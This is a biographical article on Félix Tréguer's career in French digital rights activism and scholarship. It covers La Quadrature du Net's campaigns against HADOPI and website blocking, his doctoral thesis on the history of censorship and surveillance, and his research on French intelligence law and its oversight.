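# Félix Tréguer: career in digital rights activism and research

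## Joining La Quadrature du Net, 2008 to 2013

Félix Tréguer is a French researcher and digital rights activist who writes about how states control communication, including through internet censorship, intelligence surveillance and police technology. He earned a doctorate in 2017 from the École des hautes études en sciences sociales (EHESS), a graduate school in Paris. By then he had spent eight years in La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group.

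La Quadrature du Net began in March 2008 as an informal collective of five activists: Christophe Espern, Jérémie Zimmermann, Philippe Aigrain, Gérald Sédrati-Dinet and Benjamin Sonntag. According to its *History*, they had met while campaigning against software patents and the DADVSI law, an earlier French copyright law. They expected a wave of bills that would threaten the free internet for the sake of money or security, and wanted a group to oppose them all. The name means "squaring the Net", after squaring the circle, an unsolvable problem. The founders meant that no state can control the flow of information by law and technology without damaging public freedoms.

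Their first large campaign took place in Brussels. Zimmermann described it to Benoît Sibaud (2008) in *Entretien avec La Quadrature du Net*, an interview for a French free software site. The European Parliament was about to vote on the "telecoms package", three directives that amended five older ones on communications networks. The package was supposed to protect consumers better, but Zimmermann complained that the culture industries had got vague amendments into it that would let administrative bodies watch and punish people suspected of downloading illicit content. The group went through the amendments, published a voting list on its wiki and asked citizens to phone their members of parliament. Above all, it backed amendment 138, from the French member Guy Bono, under which only a court could impose penalties that restricted a citizen's right to find and publish information. Zimmermann,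 who was judging his own campaign, credited the public outcry with delaying the vote by three weeks.

### The HADOPI law

The group worried that the telecoms package could clear the way for a bill in France. The HADOPI law of June 2009, named after the authority it created, allowed the suspension of internet access for unauthorised file sharing. Under its "graduated response" procedure, rights holders watched peer-to-peer networks, collected the IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections) of people who were sharing works, and passed them to the authority. The authority asked internet providers for the names behind the addresses and sent out warnings. People who ignored the warnings risked prosecution. La Quadrature du Net explains in *Hadopi (2009–2026)* (2026) that an IP address cannot prove that the subscriber did the downloading, so legislators made it an offence to leave one's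 connection unsecured.

The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down several provisions on 10 June 2009, as the deputy Jean-Pierre Brard later reminded the government in *Question écrite n° 132300*. The Council also held that any limit on freedom of expression online must be necessary, suited to its purpose and proportionate. La Quadrature based its next major legal argument on this requirement.

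The fight over HADOPI went on for seventeen years. In 2019 the group and three associations linked to non-profit internet provision asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to overturn the decree behind the graduated response. The court first consulted the Court of Justice of the European Union and then, on 30 April 2026, found the decree unlawful on two counts. According to the Conseil d'État's official summary, *Protecting copyright from piracy*, the decree did not ensure that providers had kept identity data separate from other data, and it let Arcom, the regulator that replaced HADOPI in 2022, link a subscriber's name to pirated works a third time without permission from a court or other independent body.

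La Quadrature called on the government to "acknowledge the death of Hadopi", but the ruling is narrower than that. In *Association La Quadrature du Net et autres* (2026), the Conseil d'État ordered the repeal of only the offending provisions. Arcom can still send the first two warnings, provided that internet providers have stored the data properly. The judges refused the culture minister's request for a twelve-month delay.

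Besides litigation of this kind, La Quadrature du Net describes its work in *About us* as legal and political analysis, lobbying of parliaments and regulators, and public education, which includes teaching other activists to protect themselves from surveillance. A small paid team does the daily work and the members decide strategy. The budget is about €500,000 a year, with almost 60% coming from individual donations and the rest from foundations, including the Open Society Foundations.

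### Two foundings

Two author biographies, about:intel's *Félix Tréguer* and openDemocracy's *Félix Tréguer*, call him a "founding member" of La Quadrature du Net. He was a founding member of the registered association, which dates from 2013, but not of the 2008 collective. Lists that include him among the 2008 founders conflate the two events.

Tréguer joined La Quadrature du Net about a year after it began. In the acknowledgements to his doctoral thesis, *Pouvoir et résistance dans l'espace public* (2017), he thanks Zimmermann, Aigrain, Sonntag and Sédrati-Dinet for asking him to join them "à l'hiver 2009". This could mean the start or the end of the year, but he also writes that by May 2011 he had been following these debates for two years, which fits early 2009 better.

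The association was founded at a meeting on 30 January 2013, though its own documents differ on the number of founders. Its statutes of March 2015 (La Quadrature du Net, 2015) named seven: Aigrain, Sonntag, Tréguer, Sédrati-Dinet, Zimmermann, Benjamin Bayart and Lionel Maurel. The group's history page lists nine, adding Laurent Chemla and Yoann Spicher. New statutes adopted on 3 April 2017 define a founding member as someone who signed the original statutes or was "co-opted since", so Chemla and Spicher were evidently co-opted between the two sets of statutes. Both lists include Tréguer but omit Espern, one of the original five.

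### The legal post and the website-blocking bill

From 2009 to 2012 Tréguer was paid to run the group's legal and institutional affairs. In its English statements, the group called him a "policy and legal analyst". His job was to read bills, find objections to them under the constitution or European law, and present those objections to legislators, judges and the press. One example of this work was the fight over website blocking in 2010 and 2011.

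The proposal was article 4 of LOPPSI, a long internal security bill that covered many unrelated subjects. It would let "the administrative authority" notify internet providers of addresses that carried sexual images of minors, and the providers would have to block them without delay. In *Question écrite n° 89588*, a written question to the interior minister, the deputy Michel Liebgott noted that the National Assembly had voted to allow blocking only on a judge's decision, and that the Senate had then removed that requirement.

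La Quadrature du Net sent its objections to the Constitutional Council in February 2011 in *Mémoire en Amicus Curiæ* (2011), a brief from an outside party to the case. The brief carries only the group's name, so Tréguer's share of the drafting is uncertain, though legal affairs were his job. The group accepted that fighting child abuse images was a legitimate aim, but argued that article 4 failed each of the three conditions from the HADOPI decision.

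On suitability, they argued that anyone determined to reach a blocked site could do so through an encrypted connection to a computer abroad, and that criminal networks had long since moved to private channels that web blocking does not affect. They cited the site of an antisemitic association, which French providers had been under a court order to block since 2006 but which people could still find through a search engine.

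They argued that blocking was unnecessary because removing material at its source worked better. In a 2009 German experiment, campaigners wrote to the hosts of 1,943 sites taken from European blocking lists. Of the 348 hosts, in 46 countries, 250 replied, and 60 sites went offline within twelve hours. A working group that checked 167 sites on the Danish and Swedish lists in September 2010 found child abuse images on only three. Hosts took down two within half an hour of being notified, and the third went offline within three hours.

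Those numbers also supported the argument on proportionality. Of the other 164 sites, 158 were already dead and six held nothing clearly illegal, so the lists mostly blocked the wrong sites. In Britain in 2008, a listing prompted by one album cover had cut most users off from Wikipedia for nearly three days. Under article 4, officials alone would draw up a secret list, with no review by a judge before or after and no route of appeal.

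The evidence on errors is strong, and the government had conceded in its impact study that blocking could affect lawful content. The case for removing content at its source is weaker than it looks. The brief's first argument was that the criminal trade had left the public web. If so, deleting web pages would miss that trade just as blocking would. The drafters' answer was more money for investigation, action against the payments, and prevention, but none of the experiments tested these measures.

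On 10 March 2011, the Council struck down thirteen provisions of the bill, by the count in Dalloz Actualité's *LOPPSI II* (2011), but left article 4 in place. The brief had asked for full review, with all three conditions applied strictly. The legal scholar Valérie Goesel le Bihan notes that the Council instead asked only whether blocking was manifestly inappropriate to its aim, even though freedom of communication was at stake. Proof that blocking worked badly was unlikely to be enough under such a lenient test.

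Tréguer's response appeared in La Quadrature du Net's *French Constitutional Council Validates Internet Censorship* (2011). He regretted that the Council had not built on its own HADOPI ruling by giving judges exclusive control over restrictions on online speech. He also noted that the European Parliament was trying to put conditions on national blocking schemes. He thought administrative blocking violated the European Convention on Human Rights, and he expected an appeal to European judges. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, quoted his remarks in its newsletter. Frédéric Sultan reworked the statement and a November 2010 memo into an English-language report on France, *French Constitutional Council validates internet censorship*.

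A few months later, a consumer protection bill proposed letting the state's consumer and fraud office ask a court to order hosts or providers to stop harm caused by online content. La Quadrature du Net opposed this too, in *Projet de loi de protection des consommateurs* (2011), even though a judge would have made the decision. The absence of a judge had been the best constitutional argument against LOPPSI, but the group also opposed any spread of network blocking.

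### The eG8 forum

Two months after the LOPPSI ruling, President Nicolas Sarkozy brought the heads of large internet, telecoms and media companies to the eG8 forum, held in a marquee in the Tuileries garden in Paris. It opened on 24 May 2011, just before a G8 summit in Deauville, and Sarkozy wanted its discussions to inform the heads of government there. Rupert Murdoch was to speak on education and Mark Zuckerberg was to close the event. Tréguer describes the forum as, in a way, the starting point of his thesis, and he opens the introduction with it.

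Sarkozy's slogan was a "civilised internet". He had been using this language since 2007, when he described the internet as territory to conquer and warned against a high-tech Far West where outlaws could plunder creative works. It shaped foreign policy in autumn 2010, when the foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, was planning an international conference on free expression online, with help for dissidents to get around censorship. Sarkozy wrote to him to object, and told him to emphasise cybercrime and promote the HADOPI law abroad. Two journalists, Laurent Checola and Damien Leloup, pointed out that the Chinese authorities had used the phrase "civilised internet" in 2006, when they launched a new part of their censorship system.

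In his opening speech, Sarkozy defended regulation on democratic grounds. He told the forum that governments are the only legitimate representatives of the general will in a democracy, and that forgetting this risks anarchy. On the second day, a group of digital rights organisations, engineers and activists responded with a declaration to the G8 and the eG8. They protested that civil society was poorly represented and called on participants to protect free expression and resist censorship and surveillance. They presented the declaration at an improvised press conference on the site, where Zimmermann represented La Quadrature alongside Jean-François Julliard of Reporters Without Borders and four American academics, including Lawrence Lessig and Yochai Benkler. The speakers called the forum a smokescreen that left out opposition to what governments, especially those of France and the United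 States, were already doing.

Tréguer saw two camps in this conflict. The first was made up of many kinds of digital activists, who used the internet for political ends and also fought over how it should work. They often distrusted the law but always claimed rights. The second was made up of states and their allies, notably telecoms and media multinationals, who wanted to reassert the order of the law. Both camps appealed to democracy. Sarkozy used the word to mean elected government, while the activists meant the democratic ideal and the rule of law, which they believed elected governments were violating.

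Tréguer calls the division schematic, and he drew it as a member of one of the camps. Some details in his own account do not fit it well. Kouchner, a member of Sarkozy's government, wanted to help people evade filtering, and the organisers had invited several of the critics who spoke at the press conference. But the division does match what Tréguer had spent two years doing. In the LOPPSI case, he had made a constitutional argument against a law passed by an elected parliament, and had lost.

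### Volunteer and co-president

Tréguer left the paid post in 2012 and stayed on as a volunteer. He became a founding member of the association in January 2013.

He later became co-president with Bayart, an engineer and long-standing figure in non-profit internet provision. La Quadrature du Net's undated page *Who are we?* lists him as both co-president and a doctoral candidate. He defended his thesis on 2 November 2017, so the joint term had begun by then unless the page was out of date. It most probably began at the April 2017 meeting, since the statutes of that month provide for more than one president, each with full power to commit the association, and for two-year board terms. The statutes barred pay for board members, so the role was unpaid, but it included the power to bring court cases in the association's name.

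Tréguer was co-president during what La Quadrature du Net's *Rapport moral pour l'année 2017* described as a complex period of transition, with tensions and doubts among its people. In 2018 the group admitted about thirty new members, most of them long-standing allies, to share in decisions that the founders had largely kept to themselves. New statutes in October 2019 replaced the board with a collective body, the "collège solidaire" (La Quadrature du Net, 2020), so the co-presidency is very unlikely to have lasted beyond that date.

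## The EHESS doctorate and the history of the internet, 2011 to 2019

While volunteering for La Quadrature du Net, Tréguer wrote a doctoral thesis in political science at the EHESS. Marcela Iacub, a research director at France's national research organisation (CNRS), supervised it at the Centre de recherches historiques. She also sat on the jury in November 2017, with Marie-Laure Basilien-Gainche of the University of Lyon III, Dominique Cardon of Sciences Po, Hervé Le Bras of the demographic institute INED, and Valérie Schafer of the CNRS.

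In his thesis, Tréguer tried to explain why most of the early digital activists' hopes had not been fulfilled. The internet had unsettled the laws, technologies and institutions that governed public debate, and for a time it seemed that they might change permanently. He went back to the fifteenth century to find out why they had not. Before the thesis, he published two articles about people who broke the law online for political ends.

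### Insurgent citizenship

In *Hacker l'espace public*, Tréguer (2014) took the idea of "insurgent citizenship" from James Holston, an anthropologist who studied Brazilian cities. Holston described people who contested urban policy outside official channels, and sometimes outside the law, and who changed what it meant in practice to be a citizen. He also found that elites responded with segregation and heavier policing. Tréguer saw the same pattern online. Press law, copyright and official secrecy shape the public sphere, meaning the places and media in which people debate politics, criticise power and circulate knowledge, much as planning rules shape a city. Some internet activists were breaking those laws and secrecy rules to shift power from the state to ordinary citizens.

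He combined this with the work of Pierre Rosanvallon, a historian of democracy. Rosanvallon argues that citizens, besides voting, watch their rulers, judge them and obstruct their decisions. Representative governments had channelled most of this activity into courts, the press and other recognised bodies. Rosanvallon had already noticed that the internet helped people to watch those in power, and Tréguer added that it also helped them to judge and obstruct. As examples, Tréguer gave a man who tweeted photographs of politicians with insults attached on an election night, and the "virtual sit-in", in which many people send requests to a server at once until the websites on it slow down or fail. Under French law, hindering a computer system in this way carried up to five years in prison.

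*Hackers vs States* (Tréguer, 2015) examines three longer cases. The first is Copwatch, a French website launched in September 2011, where anonymous volunteers published texts, photographs and videos about police misconduct. They also posted officers' names and screenshots of their social media profiles, partly to expose far-right sympathies. The interior minister, Claude Guéant, went to court, and within weeks a Paris judge ordered French internet providers to block the site, citing privacy, insult and defamation. The government said it had to act against the providers because the volunteers were anonymous. The volunteers replied that they were easy to identify and that the minister wanted to avoid a public argument about police violence. Because the case was brought against the providers, nobody spoke for the volunteers at the hearing. Activists copied the site to other servers, and it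 stayed easy to find.

The second case was WikiLeaks, which publishes secret documents and began releasing American diplomatic cables in late 2010. Senator Joe Lieberman called on companies to stop hosting it, and Amazon, three payment companies and WikiLeaks's domain name provider dropped it without any court ruling. WikiLeaks moved to OVH, a hosting company in Roubaix. Éric Besson, the French minister for the digital economy, then published a letter asking his officials how to end its hosting in France. OVH kept hosting the site because no judge had ordered it to stop.

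The third was The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that helps people find and exchange files. Its operators said they ran only an index and stored no infringing works. Swedish courts nevertheless gave the three founders prison sentences of eight to twelve months and ordered them to pay €5 million in damages between them. Courts in at least ten EU countries told internet providers to block the site.

All three groups maintained that they were acting legally. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, appealed to the free speech clause of the American constitution. The Copwatch volunteers made it a rule not to publish officers' home addresses or details of their families. Tréguer called this stance "para-legality", playing on two senses of the prefix. The activists acted *beyond* particular laws and used higher principles, such as human rights, as a *shield against* those laws.

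Arguments based on freedom of expression seldom succeeded in court. The European Court of Human Rights had rejected an application from two of The Pirate Bay's founders in 2013, and Tréguer expected it to rule against Copwatch and WikiLeaks too. He wrote that activists lacked money and legal openings, but that the main obstacle was that judges saw the internet as unruly and sided with the state to restore order.

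That left two ways to resist. Activists could use technical disobedience, such as copied sites and virtual sit-ins, or campaign to change the law, as La Quadrature du Net did. Tréguer feared that disobedience would provoke more repression, with both sides going further outside the law. A London court had already sentenced a 22-year-old to eighteen months in prison for joining sit-ins against the payment companies that had dropped WikiLeaks. In 2014 he concluded that only legal reform could restore representative governments' legitimacy to regulate the internet.

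He drew partly on his own experience as a legal analyst, and described himself as moving between the roles of activist, advocate and scholar. His involvement gave him good access to the campaigns, but it also shows in the flattering name he chose for them, "insurgent citizenship". The term covers very different acts. Copwatch published officers' personal details, which troubled even some supporters of filming the police, and Tréguer concedes that file sharing may at first seem less relevant to political emancipation. The concept provides no way to decide which of these acts a democracy should legalise. He ended the 2015 article by asking how the law could make room for certain kinds of disobedience, but did not say which.

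### The police of the public sphere

In the thesis, Tréguer used the term "police of the public sphere" for what the activists were fighting. He took the word "police" from the philosopher Jacques Rancière, who uses it for the ways in which power assigns people their places in society and makes the rules of government look like laws of nature. Tréguer identified five strategies by which states police public debate: censorship, surveillance of the population, secrecy, propaganda, and centralised control of communication technology. He set Rosanvallon's three activities of watching, judging and obstructing against these strategies.

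Tréguer drew most on Michel Foucault, from whom he took the view that power and resistance develop in response to each other. He also followed Foucault in treating the public sphere as a mixture of laws, institutions, technologies and ideas. If that is right, a new technology cannot transform public debate by itself, which partly answers his question.

Tréguer's method was unusual for a study of the internet. He covered more than five centuries so that he could set distant events side by side. He drew on the sociologist Bruno Latour's image of time as a spiral, in which moments many years apart can lie close together on neighbouring loops. He chose past episodes because they echoed current struggles and might help activists plan. He acknowledged that he was interpreting the past, and allowed himself some value judgements and, in moderation, anachronism. For the recent French material, he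 used archived websites and about half a dozen interviews with leading activists.

Tréguer says that one of his main findings is a kind of inertia, with the same practices and arguments returning over the centuries, and that neither the French Revolution nor the internet made a clean break. That finding is less surprising given that he picked episodes because they resemble the present, which makes such continuity more likely to appear. He admits in the conclusion that so long a history is sometimes superficial, and offers it partly as a programme for further research.

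### From print to the "war on terror"

The first of the four parts runs from the invention of printing to the twentieth century. Tréguer argues that the modern state and the policing of the public sphere grew up together during and after the wars of religion. In 1576 the jurist Jean Bodin defended close surveillance of the population, arguing that only cheats would object to it and honest people had nothing to fear. Cardinal Richelieu, the chief minister of Louis XIII, hired pamphleteers to defend his policies and had his advisers report attacks on him. The Revolution opened a debate about free expression and democracy, but the liberal governments that followed kept the old strategies and justified them differently.

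The second part covers computing from 1930 to 1990. Computers began as tools of bureaucracy and war. After 1945, some scientists and members of the American counterculture tried to turn them into tools of emancipation. In France, people who feared for civil liberties strongly opposed plans to computerise government, and a group called CLODO sabotaged computer installations. Tréguer uses this history to explain why the internet has always served both control and liberation, though many later activists remembered only the liberation.

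In the third part, which covers 1990 to 2001, police crackdowns on hackers lead to the first digital rights organisations. Activists fight over encryption and online censorship, and at first they hold off the most repressive plans. They also resist growing commercial control of the network by campaigning against strict copyright, building non-profit internet providers and running their own servers for social movements.

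The fourth part is about how states recovered between 2001 and 2017. They used the "war on terror" to justify more surveillance, and defended their secrets harder after WikiLeaks. They also punished online protest. In 2015 a court in Nancy gave three environmental activists suspended prison sentences for virtual sit-ins against the websites of the Lorraine regional council and the national agency for radioactive waste. Their lawyer complained that lorry drivers who block a motorway are not prosecuted.

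Tréguer thinks terrorism was only part of the reason for this turn. States had organised their power around territory and then around population, and they now had to control flows of goods, people and information that crossed borders quickly. Courts were too slow for this, so governments turned to the companies that ran the networks and held the data. He calls this a test, which the state passed by bringing the large internet companies into its machinery.

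### Censorship from the printing licence to the blocking order

Censorship best illustrates the argument over the whole period. A 1316 rule forbade Paris booksellers to refuse a book to anyone who wished to copy it. Print ended this freedom. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI told the archbishops of the Rhineland to make printers report impious works, and asked civil authorities to license the trade. In 1521 King Francis I required theologians to examine religious books before anyone printed them. In 1535, after Protestants had put up posters attacking the Mass, the crown banned printing altogether, but it could not enforce the ban and lifted it a month later. From 1563 anyone who printed a book without the royal council's approval risked hanging.

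The crown got better results by making allies of the printers. Under a system of "privileges" set up in 1566, it gave a printer permission to publish a book and a temporary monopoly on selling it. In the next century, Richelieu gave the leading Paris booksellers almost unlimited monopolies, and in return they policed the trade. This worked only partly. The authorities sent nearly a thousand people to the Bastille over book offences between 1659 and 1789, yet historians estimate that more than half the books circulating in France in the later eighteenth century came from presses abroad.

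The revolutionaries were the first to end control before publication, but governments repeatedly restored and abolished it for most of the next century. In the 1830s, after the government had one of his plays taken off the stage, Victor Hugo told a Paris court that the law on expression should be "repressive and not preventive". He meant that people should be free to publish and answer to a judge afterwards if they broke the law. The press law of 29 July 1881 adopted this principle, although theatres had to submit their plays to censors until 1906.

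French lawyers usually reserve "censorship" for bans before publication, and by that definition the 1881 law almost abolished it. Tréguer prefers the definition of Jean-Jacques Pauvert, a publisher who defended his editions of the Marquis de Sade in court in the 1950s. Pauvert held that censorship occurs whenever any power, by any means, stops people from expressing themselves as they choose. By this definition, the 1881 law kept censorship in place but transferred it to judges.

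Tréguer describes website blocking under LOPPSI as the return of administrative censorship to French law. Later measures against terrorism and hate speech took more decisions away from judges. He also sees the dealings between governments and internet companies as a new stage of the arrangement kings once had with printers, in which private businesses do some of the state's policing. But he notes that the large internet companies depend much less on any one state than the printers did.

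The wide definition makes continuity easy to find, but it hides how much changed in 1881. A writer who can publish first and argue before a judge later is far freer than one who needs a licence. LOPPSI moved the decision from judges back to the administration, although blocking, unlike the old licence, comes after publication.

### Human rights and a low-tech internet

In the conclusion of the thesis, Tréguer takes up Foucault's question of how people can gain new abilities through technology without also strengthening the power others hold over them. He looks at the two main tools of digital activists, law and technology, and finds that activists have expected too much of both.

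Tréguer criticises the habit of calling each new security measure a "state of exception", as if governments had suspended a basically sound legal order. Parliaments passed these measures as ordinary laws, and constitutional courts approved most of them. He agrees with the political scientist Didier Bigo that liberal states produce illiberal practices, even if they also restrain them. Judges can strike down the worst excesses, but when they impose conditions on mass surveillance or censorship, they also legitimise these practices. Tréguer adds that talk of dictatorship does not persuade people because it does not match their experience.

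Tréguer still thinks activists should invoke human rights and keep going to court, but he wants them to connect their cases to people's actual experiences. His examples include Muslim families whose homes and data the police had searched without good reason, and anti-racist activists whose posts the large platforms had removed. He prefers the view of the philosopher Claude Lefort that human rights are never fully defined, so people can always use them to demand something that the law does not yet grant. The philosopher Gilles Deleuze, by contrast, had dismissed human rights as empty abstractions, and the sociologist Geoffroy de Lagasnerie had suggested that dissidents try to escape citizenship. Tréguer thinks trying to escape citizenship is dangerous, because a state can treat people who renounce it as enemies.

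This is a convincing account of why a campaign can win in court and still lose politically. It is less helpful to a lawyer deciding whether to bring a case, since both winning and losing may legitimise the policy. Tréguer asks activists to anticipate such effects but gives them no rule for doing so.

Tréguer argues that activists had ignored the material costs of computing. He cites estimates that the internet used more than 7% of the world's electricity, that less than a quarter of a smartphone's mass could be recycled, and that 30% to 60% of electronic waste was exported illegally. He also expected connected objects, "big data" and artificial intelligence to widen the gap between citizens and the large organisations that control computing power. He found allies in Écran total, a French group of farmers, teachers, social workers, bakers and others, who complained that software was breaking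 their work into standard steps and taking away their skills.

His alternative is a "low-tech" internet. It would probably be slower, with simpler machines that users could repair and control, and local communities would manage it as a shared resource. He wanted activists to begin by building secure services for other social movements, while remaining visible on the commercial platforms where most people were. He also asks whether everything digital that does not serve human communication is superfluous, which would rule out a great deal, including most scientific computing. He does not estimate what a low-tech network would cost or how many people it could serve.

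### A loss of faith

In the thesis, Tréguer also examines his own beliefs. He had been convinced that the internet would make free expression democratic, open up governments, break the hold of the big media and become a universal library. Looking back, he calls himself a naive product of a culture that worships technology. By 2017, as he saw it, a few companies dominated the network and intelligence agencies used it for surveillance on a scale few had imagined. He described digital activism as moribund. Bayart, his colleague at La Quadrature du Net, had told him in an interview that the front lines were the same as twenty years earlier, only with deeper trenches.

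Tréguer says his doubts began before he joined the group in 2009, but his articles suggest his views took longer to change. In 2014 he still put his hopes in legal reform. In 2015 he wrote that the internet freedom movement was in its infancy, and quoted with approval the anthropologist Gabriella Coleman, who thought "geeks" were building one of the most vibrant civil liberties movements ever seen.

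Tréguer probably lost faith in technology first and in legal reform later. He writes that he had planned the thesis under the influence of American law professors such as Lawrence Lessig and Yochai Benkler, who believed that good laws could protect the freedoms of the early internet. During the research he came to think that they misunderstood power, because they treated repression as a fault in an essentially democratic system. Meanwhile, France had passed a new surveillance law and, after the Paris attacks of November 2015, declared a state of emergency. La Quadrature du Net had opposed the growth of surveillance but could not stop it.

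In 2019 Fayard published his book on the same history, *L'utopie déchue* ("The fallen utopia"). Its title emphasizes disappointment, whereas the thesis title had given equal weight to power and resistance. A later edition has the more neutral title *Contre-histoire d'Internet*, taken from the subtitle of the thesis.

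## Research posts and the study of surveillance, 2014 to 2023

Tréguer began studying intelligence agencies well before he finished his thesis. While still a doctoral candidate, he became a research assistant at CERI, the Sciences Po centre for international studies in Paris. Over the following decade he worked on a series of funded projects, most of them about surveillance.

### Projects and affiliations

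The French National Research Agency funded the first project, UTIC, which was on the uses of communications surveillance technology. At CERI, Tréguer worked with the political scientist Didier Bigo, whose ideas about illiberal practices he used in his thesis. By October 2016 his title was junior researcher.

Between 2016 and 2018 he also wrote reports for netCommons, an EU-funded project on community networks, which are internet networks that their users build and run. He did this work at the CNRS communication sciences institute (ISCC), partly with Mélanie Dulong de Rosnay. His profile on HAL, the French open archive, lists his guidelines for policy-makers and an 85-page report the two wrote on how these networks campaign politically. A handbook for people setting up a network followed in 2019.

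Tréguer also studied the activists he had joined in 2009. In the article *Building and Defending the Alternative Internet*, Pétin and Tréguer (2018) used archives and interviews to trace French digital rights activism back to the mid-1990s. They found that the same small group of people set up alternative internet providers and then took up political advocacy. This group had exceptional influence on early internet policy, but began to lose it in the early 2000s.

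Tréguer then returned to CERI as a postdoctoral researcher on GUARDINT, a project about who oversees intelligence agencies. He published a working paper for it in November 2019 and explained its aims a few months later in a CERI interview with Miriam Périer, *Internet Censorship, Surveillance and Algorithmic Governmentality*. He also became editor-in-chief of about:intel, a website on intelligence and its oversight, and worked as a project consultant for the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank now called interface.

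During these years he was also an associate researcher at the CNRS Centre Internet et Société. An associate researcher is attached to a laboratory but not necessarily employed by it, and none of his profiles lists a permanent CNRS post. His biography in a book published in November 2023 still lists him as an associate researcher there and as a former postdoctoral fellow.

### The Snowden paradox

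In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, who had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency. The documents showed that the NSA and its British partner were intercepting internet traffic on a vast scale. Two years later France passed a law authorising such programmes, although many people had expected governments to cut them back. Tréguer (2017) set out to explain the French decision in *Intelligence Reform and the Snowden Paradox*.

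Tréguer begins his account with a January 2008 meeting in President Sarkozy's office. The head of the DGSE, the foreign intelligence agency, warned Sarkozy that France was falling behind because communications had moved to the internet. But almost two dozen submarine cables came ashore in France, and the DGSE could tap them. Sarkozy worried about the cost and the doubtful legality, then agreed to spend €700 million over five years and hire more than 600 people. Six months later, a station near Marseille was copying traffic from international cables and sending it to Paris. The account of the meeting comes from a single journalist, Vincent Jauvert, who published it in July 2015 and quoted former senior officials.

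The programme's only apparent legal cover was a clause in a 1991 wiretapping law that let the DGSE intercept radio transmissions without oversight. Officials later called such practices "a-legal". Tréguer had used a similar word, "para-legality", for activists who broke particular laws in the name of higher principles, but he refused to apply it to the state. A state needs a public and detailed law to intrude on people's privacy, and without one, he wrote, the intrusion is plainly illegal.

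In a July 2008 white paper, the government admitted that intelligence work lacked a clear legal framework. That September, a public outcry over EDVIGE, a domestic intelligence database, apparently ended plans for a new law. In May 2013, Jean-Jacques Urvoas, a Socialist deputy, warned in a report that the European Court of Human Rights might condemn France, but no human rights group reacted.

Snowden's first revelations came about two weeks later, and French campaigners mostly treated them as a story about the Americans and the British. Urvoas denied that France did anything similar. In July *Le Monde* reported that the DGSE was spying on all French communications, which was technically impossible, and the exaggeration made the whole report easy to dismiss. Tréguer also faults his own group, La Quadrature du Net, for focusing on the EU's data protection regulation and going after internet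 companies rather than intelligence agencies.

That autumn, parliament used a military planning bill to give agencies real-time access to metadata, the records of who communicates with whom, when and where. Human rights groups noticed only after an industry association that included Google and Facebook protested, and by then it was too late. In January 2014 the embarrassed groups formed a coalition, which La Quadrature soon asked to join. The government seems to have slowed its plans for a wider law.

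The January 2015 attacks in Paris removed the political obstacle. Prime Minister Manuel Valls presented an intelligence bill as part of the response and fast-tracked it. The National Assembly backed it by 438 to 86 and the Senate by 252 to 67. The Assembly passed the final text on 24 June, the day the French public learned that the NSA had listened to the country's last three presidents, as The Intercept reported in *France Protests NSA Spying, Passes New Surveillance Law* (2015).

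The Intelligence Act of July 2015 legalised the DGSE's cable tapping, although Valls insisted that the law had nothing to do with the practices Snowden had revealed. It set weaker safeguards for "international" communications, even though messages between two people in France often travel through other countries. The act let agencies hack computers and gave their officers immunity for hacking abroad. It also allowed "black boxes", devices on telecoms networks that automatically scan metadata for signs of terrorism. Agencies could now use surveillance to promote major foreign policy interests or prevent collective violence. The prime minister authorises each measure after an opinion from a new oversight commission, the CNCTR, but does not have to follow that opinion.

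Tréguer calls this outcome the Snowden paradox. The revelations gave opponents evidence to use in court, so governments had more reason to legalise their programmes, and fear of terrorism then made this politically possible. He uses the political scientist Sidney Tarrow's phrase "rule by law" to describe a state that stays within the law by rewriting it to fit what the state already does.

The sequence of events is well documented, but it does not prove that Snowden's revelations led to the French law. Officials had wanted such a law since 2008, and by Tréguer's account the protests of late 2013 probably delayed it. It is safer to say that the revelations failed to prevent legalisation. Events in Britain and Germany support him on this point, since both countries also wrote large-scale surveillance into law in 2016.

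### The court cases

Tréguer ended the article with some hope. Now that surveillance had a public legal basis, opponents could challenge it, and judges might "turn the paradox on its head". La Quadrature du Net was already bringing such challenges alongside non-profit internet providers, including French Data Network, whose history Tréguer also studied. His profiles describe him as an adviser who took part in the litigation, but it is uncertain how much of the briefs he wrote.

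Tréguer's *Overview of France's Intelligence Legal Framework* (2021) describes the effects of three rulings, the first of which concerned metadata. After the Nice attack of 2016, parliament extended real-time metadata collection from people identified as terrorist threats to people in the "entourage" of anyone likely to be linked to a threat. La Quadrature challenged the extension, and as a result of the Constitutional Council's ruling on 4 August 2017, the law now caps the number of people whom agencies can follow in this way at one time. In 2020 the cap was 720.

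On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* that automated scanning of everyone's metadata was a particularly serious intrusion, because it covered even people with no link to terrorism. A state could use it only while facing a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, and only for a strictly limited time. A court or an independent body with binding powers had to be able to review its use.

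The case then returned to the Conseil d'État, which ruled on 21 April 2021. It accepted the European conditions but found that France met the main one, because the threat to its security was more or less permanent. The government now has to declare the threat each year by decree, and can then keep requiring companies to retain everyone's metadata. However, the judges said that the CNCTR's opinions should be binding. According to Tréguer, the government refused to include this in the intelligence reform that parliament passed that July.

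The associations therefore established an important principle in Luxembourg, but the ruling in Paris removed most of its practical value. This outcome was closer to the warning in Tréguer's thesis, that judges who set conditions on mass surveillance also legitimise it, than to his hopes of 2017. Still, the cap on real-time tracking does restrict surveillance, and the annual declaration, which can be contested, exists only because of the litigation.

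### What French oversight lacks

For GUARDINT, Tréguer examined how well the CNCTR could supervise the agencies. He summarised the results for about:intel in *Major oversight gaps in the French intelligence legal framework* (2022).

The largest gap in oversight is that the law forbids the CNCTR to check data that French agencies exchange with foreign ones, although exchanges with the NSA had grown quickly since an agreement in late 2015. The commission warned that agencies could use this "black hole" to get information from abroad that they could not legally collect at home. It also has no right to inspect the agencies' databases, so it cannot be sure that they contain only what the prime minister authorised.

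The agencies never tell people that they have been watched, even when doing so would no longer harm an investigation. German law provides for such notice, with exceptions. French law also has no rules on infiltrating activist groups or monitoring social media. These omissions mattered more as the agencies grew. Their staff had increased by 30% since 2015, and the share of surveillance measures aimed at social movements rose from 6% in 2017 to more than 14% in 2020.

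The 2021 reform instead gave agencies more powers. They may now keep collected data for up to five years to develop and train their software, a change Tréguer links to their growing use of artificial intelligence.

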